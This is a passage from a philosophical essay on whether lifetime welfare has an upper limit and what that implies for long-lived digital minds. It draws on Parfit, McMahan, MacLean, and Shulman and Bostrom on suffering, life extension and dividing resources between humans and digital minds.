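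A defender of the limit might say that the division matters. If a complete change of character in effect makes you someone else, as Williams thought, the new person might find value in what had bored the old one. That could explain why a changing mind's later years are worth more than an unchanging mind's. But it would also mean that engineers could greatly increase the value of a mind's existence by erasing its memories and aims every century. Parfit accepts that some losses of connectedness are improvements, such as losing one's laziness or fear of flying, but most of us would not want to lose everything we remember and care about.

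Jeff McMahan's view in *The Ethics of Killing* deals better with gradual change. He distinguishes the goods of someone's whole life from her *time-relative interests*, which depend on how closely she is now connected to the later self who would enjoy those goods. On this view, a fetus that dies may lose a long and happy life, but it has only a weak interest in avoiding death because it has little psychological connection to the person it would become.

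McMahan's view limits how strong a mind's interest in its own future can be. Suppose connections lose half their strength every 100 subjective years. If a digital mind could live for ever at level 7, its interest in doing so would be worth 7 × 100 ÷ ln 2, or about 1,010 units. The interest would be worth about 296 units for a human with fifty years left at the same level, whose connections fade at the same rate. So the digital mind has only about 3.4 times as much at stake.

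But McMahan's view does not limit lifetime welfare. Under the shrinking weights we considered earlier, year 10,000 of a life hardly counts even when it arrives. On McMahan's view, that year counts for little in advance but fully when it arrives, and a 10,000-year-old mind's interest in the next year is as strong as a young mind's. Critics also object to ignoring interests that nobody has yet. A mind's agony in 10,000 years seems to matter just as much as agony today, however little the mind now has in common with its later self.

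### The same years in more lives

A limit on each life favours dividing the same number of years among more people. MacLean (2024), in *Longevity*, reaches a similar conclusion about humans for different reasons. He compares two worlds with the same constant population. Everyone lives for 80 years in World A and for 100 years in World B. In both worlds, people stay healthy and then decline at the same rate before death. Over five centuries, about 25% more people live in World A. If everyone is always at level 7, World A is about 9% better by the levelled-off sum.

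MacLean prefers World A because it has more young people and more room for immigrants, who bring new ideas and energy. He also thinks that the twenty extra years in World B don't usually make a life more valuable. You may have a good reason to want another weekend at the beach, but your life won't be less valuable if you don't get it. When a friend dies, we don't say that his life was good but it was a pity about that toothache twenty years ago. Vermeer's achievement is no smaller because he left only 36 paintings. MacLean thinks Manet's last flower paintings do add to the value of Manet's life, but because of their quality, not because they increased the number of his great works.

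These examples are better evidence about how we assess a life from outside than about how good it is for the person who lives it. Ten more happy years might have been good for Vermeer even if they added nothing to his reputation. It's also possible that 10,000 weekends could make a noticeable difference to a life even if a single weekend doesn't.

MacLean rejects what John Broome calls "complete utilitarianism", the view that it makes no difference how well-being is divided among lives. Broome rejects it too, but because he prefers longer lives. Even he isn't sure it would be better for a 100-year-old to live another century than for a new person to live a hundred years. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, says many people would rather extend a happy life than create a new one with the same welfare, but it is hard to find a fully convincing justification for this in the literature.

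*Life Extension versus Replacement* (Arrhenius 2008) discusses the same preference and examines two ideas that seem to support it. One is critical-level utilitarianism, on which a life makes the world better only if its welfare is above some positive level. If we add up welfare within each life in the ordinary way, a critical level of 100 favours a single life of 100,000 years, which contributes 699,900 units, over a thousand lives of 100 years, which together contribute 600,000. But if we use the levelled-off sum, the thousand lives are better unless the critical level is above about 411. At that level, an ordinary human life, worth 359, would make the world worse.

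The other idea is comparativism, the view that an outcome is worse if people are worse off in it than they could have been. This counts against letting an existing mind die but not against failing to create a new one. But if the existing mind's lifetime welfare is already close to L, dying would make it only very slightly worse off, so comparativism gives us little reason to keep it running.

MacLean's social argument is also weaker for digital minds. A thousand new copies of the same program would not bring a thousand new perspectives. And he grants that our idea of a full life depends on how long people can expect to live. Among digital minds that usually last 10,000 years, a death at 100 might seem as premature as the death of a small child does to us.

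### What is another year worth?

If lifetime welfare levels off, a mind gains less from each extra year as it gets older. The table shows how much another subjective year at level 7 would add to four lives that have been at that level from the start.

| Who gets the year | Gain in lifetime welfare |
|---|---|
| New digital mind | 6.95 |
| Human aged 30 | 4.75 |
| Digital mind aged 1,000 | 0.11 |
| Digital mind aged 10,000 | 0.0014 |

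The human would gain about 3,400 times as much as the 10,000-year-old mind. Even with a speed factor of 1,000, that mind would gain only 1.3 units in a calendar year. But a new mind with the same speed factor would gain 875 units in its first calendar year, about 184 times as much as the human. After that, it could gain at most another 125 units, so its claim would be very strong at first and then fade.

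This affects a problem that Shulman and Bostrom raise about universal basic income. If governments paid everyone the same amount, and the number of digital minds kept growing, the payment might fall below what a human needs to survive. If governments instead spent the money where it did the most good, they might give a digital mind a year of life rather than a human a day. By our formula, a day is worth about 0.013 units to the 30-year-old human, over nine times what a year is worth to the 10,000-year-old mind. But a year is worth more than 500 times as much to a new mind as a day is to the human.

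So a limit on each life prevents a few very old digital minds from having outsized claims, but a large number of young ones could still have outsized claims together. Shulman and Bostrom suggest restricting how fast digital minds reproduce, and argue that we would accept similar rules for ourselves. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, governments would probably require them to show beforehand that they could support the children. Mathers adds that fairness may not require equal payments. Many countries give disabled people benefits that others don't get, and few people call this unfair discrimination. If humans need more than digital minds to survive, a government could give humans more for the same reason.

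A person's claim to another year may also not depend on how much that year adds to her lifetime welfare. MacLean disagrees with Williams about boredom and sees no reason why we should ever stop enjoying our lives. He thinks that someone who has lived a full life can still have an interest in continuing, even if more years wouldn't make her life more valuable. If claims depend on such interests, the 10,000-year-old mind may have as strong a claim as the human. In reply to a related objection, MacLean says that public policy doesn't have to follow from adding up individual interests, since we also care about justice and about what we leave to future generations. But he argues only against spending money to lengthen lives, and he also says that we don't kill people to make room for others. Deleting an old mind to free its hardware looks more like killing it than like declining to fund research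 on ageing.

### Does suffering have a limit too?

The levelled-off sum levels off for bad lives just as it does for good ones. If a digital mind spends 1,000 subjective years in torture at level −10, its lifetime welfare is −909. If the torture lasts a million years, it is about −1,000. The extra 999,000 years make the life worse by 91 units, about as much as the first ten years did. Almost everyone would object to this, except perhaps Plotinus, who thought that misery doesn't grow with time unless the sufferer's condition gets worse.

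Parfit considers a similar limit for whole populations, the Limited Suffering Principle, which implies that once there is enough suffering in the world, it is hardly bad at all if more people suffer. To test it, he imagines two hells. In one, ten innocent people are in agony for fifty years. In the other, ten million are in the same agony for fifty years minus a day. He thinks that the second hell is plainly worse, and that the badness of extra suffering never declines. His judgement about numbers of people seems just as convincing about years, since the last year of a thousand-year torture is as terrible to go through as the first.

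The natural response is to limit only the good, since boredom and finished stories are no reason to think that late pain matters less. On this asymmetrical view, a digital mind that spends 100,000 subjective years at level −10 has a lifetime welfare of −1,000,000, which outweighs a thousand of the best possible lives.

It also has strange implications for happy lives. Suppose a digital mind spends one hour of every year in agony at level −10 and is otherwise always at level 7. The agony subtracts about 0.0011 units a year. After about 876,000 subjective years, the total suffering exceeds 1,000 units, which is more than the mind's happiness can ever be worth. Its life then counts as worse than nothing, although it has been happy more than 99.98% of the time. Parfit finds the same problem with populations and calls it the Ridiculous Conclusion. If happiness has a limit but suffering does not,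 a large enough population of people with wonderful lives is worse than a smaller one with ordinary lives, because each wonderful life contains a little intense suffering.

The problem gets worse if we can divide one existence into many lives. After a million years, the mind's life is worth about −141. If we count those years as 10,000 lives of a century each, every life is worth about 412, and the total is over four million. Dividing the same years among many people turns a bad outcome into an extremely good one. This resembles Parfit's Absurd Conclusion, in which the same future people make the world much better if they live in different centuries and much worse if they all live in the same century.

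One way out is to say that suffering counts without limit only when nothing compensates for it. Parfit considers this for populations and calls suffering compensated when it occurs in a life worth living. Within a single life, we could say that an hour of agony is compensated if the year it belongs to is good overall. The happy mind then has no uncompensated suffering. But we could just as well divide its life into hours, and then each hour of agony would be uncompensated. MacLean thinks that toothaches don't affect the value of a life but that severe, prolonged pain can. This distinction might help with minor pains, but it helps less with an hour of agony every year.

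Parfit concludes that we have to give up the asymmetry. He can't believe that extra suffering eventually stops mattering, so he removes the limit on how much good a larger population can contain. Someone who accepts the parallel argument about single lives would have to give up L.

Another argument against the asymmetry is that we may be generalising from human pain. Shulman and Bostrom explain why evolution might have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures. An animal that stays in a fire for a few moments can lose all its chances to reproduce, while no single meal or mating gains it nearly as much. Engineers could give a digital mind pleasures as intense as its pains. That might change how much pleasure we think would make up for an hour of agony. But it doesn't explain why a thousandth year of agony would matter less than the first, so it doesn't support a limit on suffering.

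If suffering has no limit but happiness does, the most important fact about long-lived digital minds may be how badly their lives could go. Shulman and Bostrom think people with very different values could agree to prevent superhumanly bad lives, since humanity can flourish without them.

### Dividing resources with humans

Shulman and Bostrom also propose a compromise between giving all resources to humans and giving them all to super-beneficiaries. Super-beneficiaries would get 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, this is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom guess that from an ordinary human point of view it might be over 90% as good as giving humans everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that 0.01% would be a vast amount.

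Mathers notes that they don't spell out the argument for the 90%. Presumably they think that once people are rich enough, more wealth does little for them. He also points out that Bostrom was earlier less sure of this, because advanced technology might offer humans expensive new ways of being extremely happy. A limit on lifetime welfare would support the guess. If 0.01% of the world's resources were enough to bring every human close to L, the other 99.99% could add very little to their lifetime welfare.

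But if we care only about total welfare, the limit gives us no reason to leave humans the 0.01%. Suppose the resources that support one human could support ten digital minds, each at least as well off as she is. Replacing her with them would increase the total even if no life could be better than hers, and so would replacing every other human in the same way. Giving extra weight to the worse off wouldn't change this, because each replacement creates ten good lives and removes only one.

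Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, says that to keep adding up utilities without giving everything to Nozick's utility monster, we seem to need a boundary between normal and extreme cases. A limit on the welfare each life can count for would separate ordinary lives from those with enormous welfare. But it would not limit the combined claims of an enormous number of ordinary lives, and Kent thinks population ethics has neglected the questions that replication raises.

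Group prioritarians try to protect humans in another way. They hold that extra welfare matters less when it goes to a group that already has a lot. Suppose that digital minds produce 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources as humans do, and that a group's contribution to the value of the world is the square root of its total welfare. If humans get x% of the resources and digital minds get y%, the best division is the one that maximises

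√x + √(1,000 × y)

which gives humans about 0.1%. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get 0.01%, the same share as in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. If we used logarithms instead of square roots, each group would get half, however efficient the digital minds were.

On this view, it doesn't matter whether a group's welfare comes from a few enormous lives or many ordinary ones, so the view also deals with large populations, which a limit on each life does not. But the result depends heavily on which function we choose and what counts as a group. If every individual were a separate group, the view would become ordinary prioritarianism, and replacing humans would again be an improvement. Treating all digital minds as one group is also hard to justify, since Shulman and Bostrom expect some of them to differ from each other more than a human mind differs from a cat's.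 With a logarithmic function, counting nine kinds of digital mind as separate groups instead of one would reduce the human share from half to a tenth.
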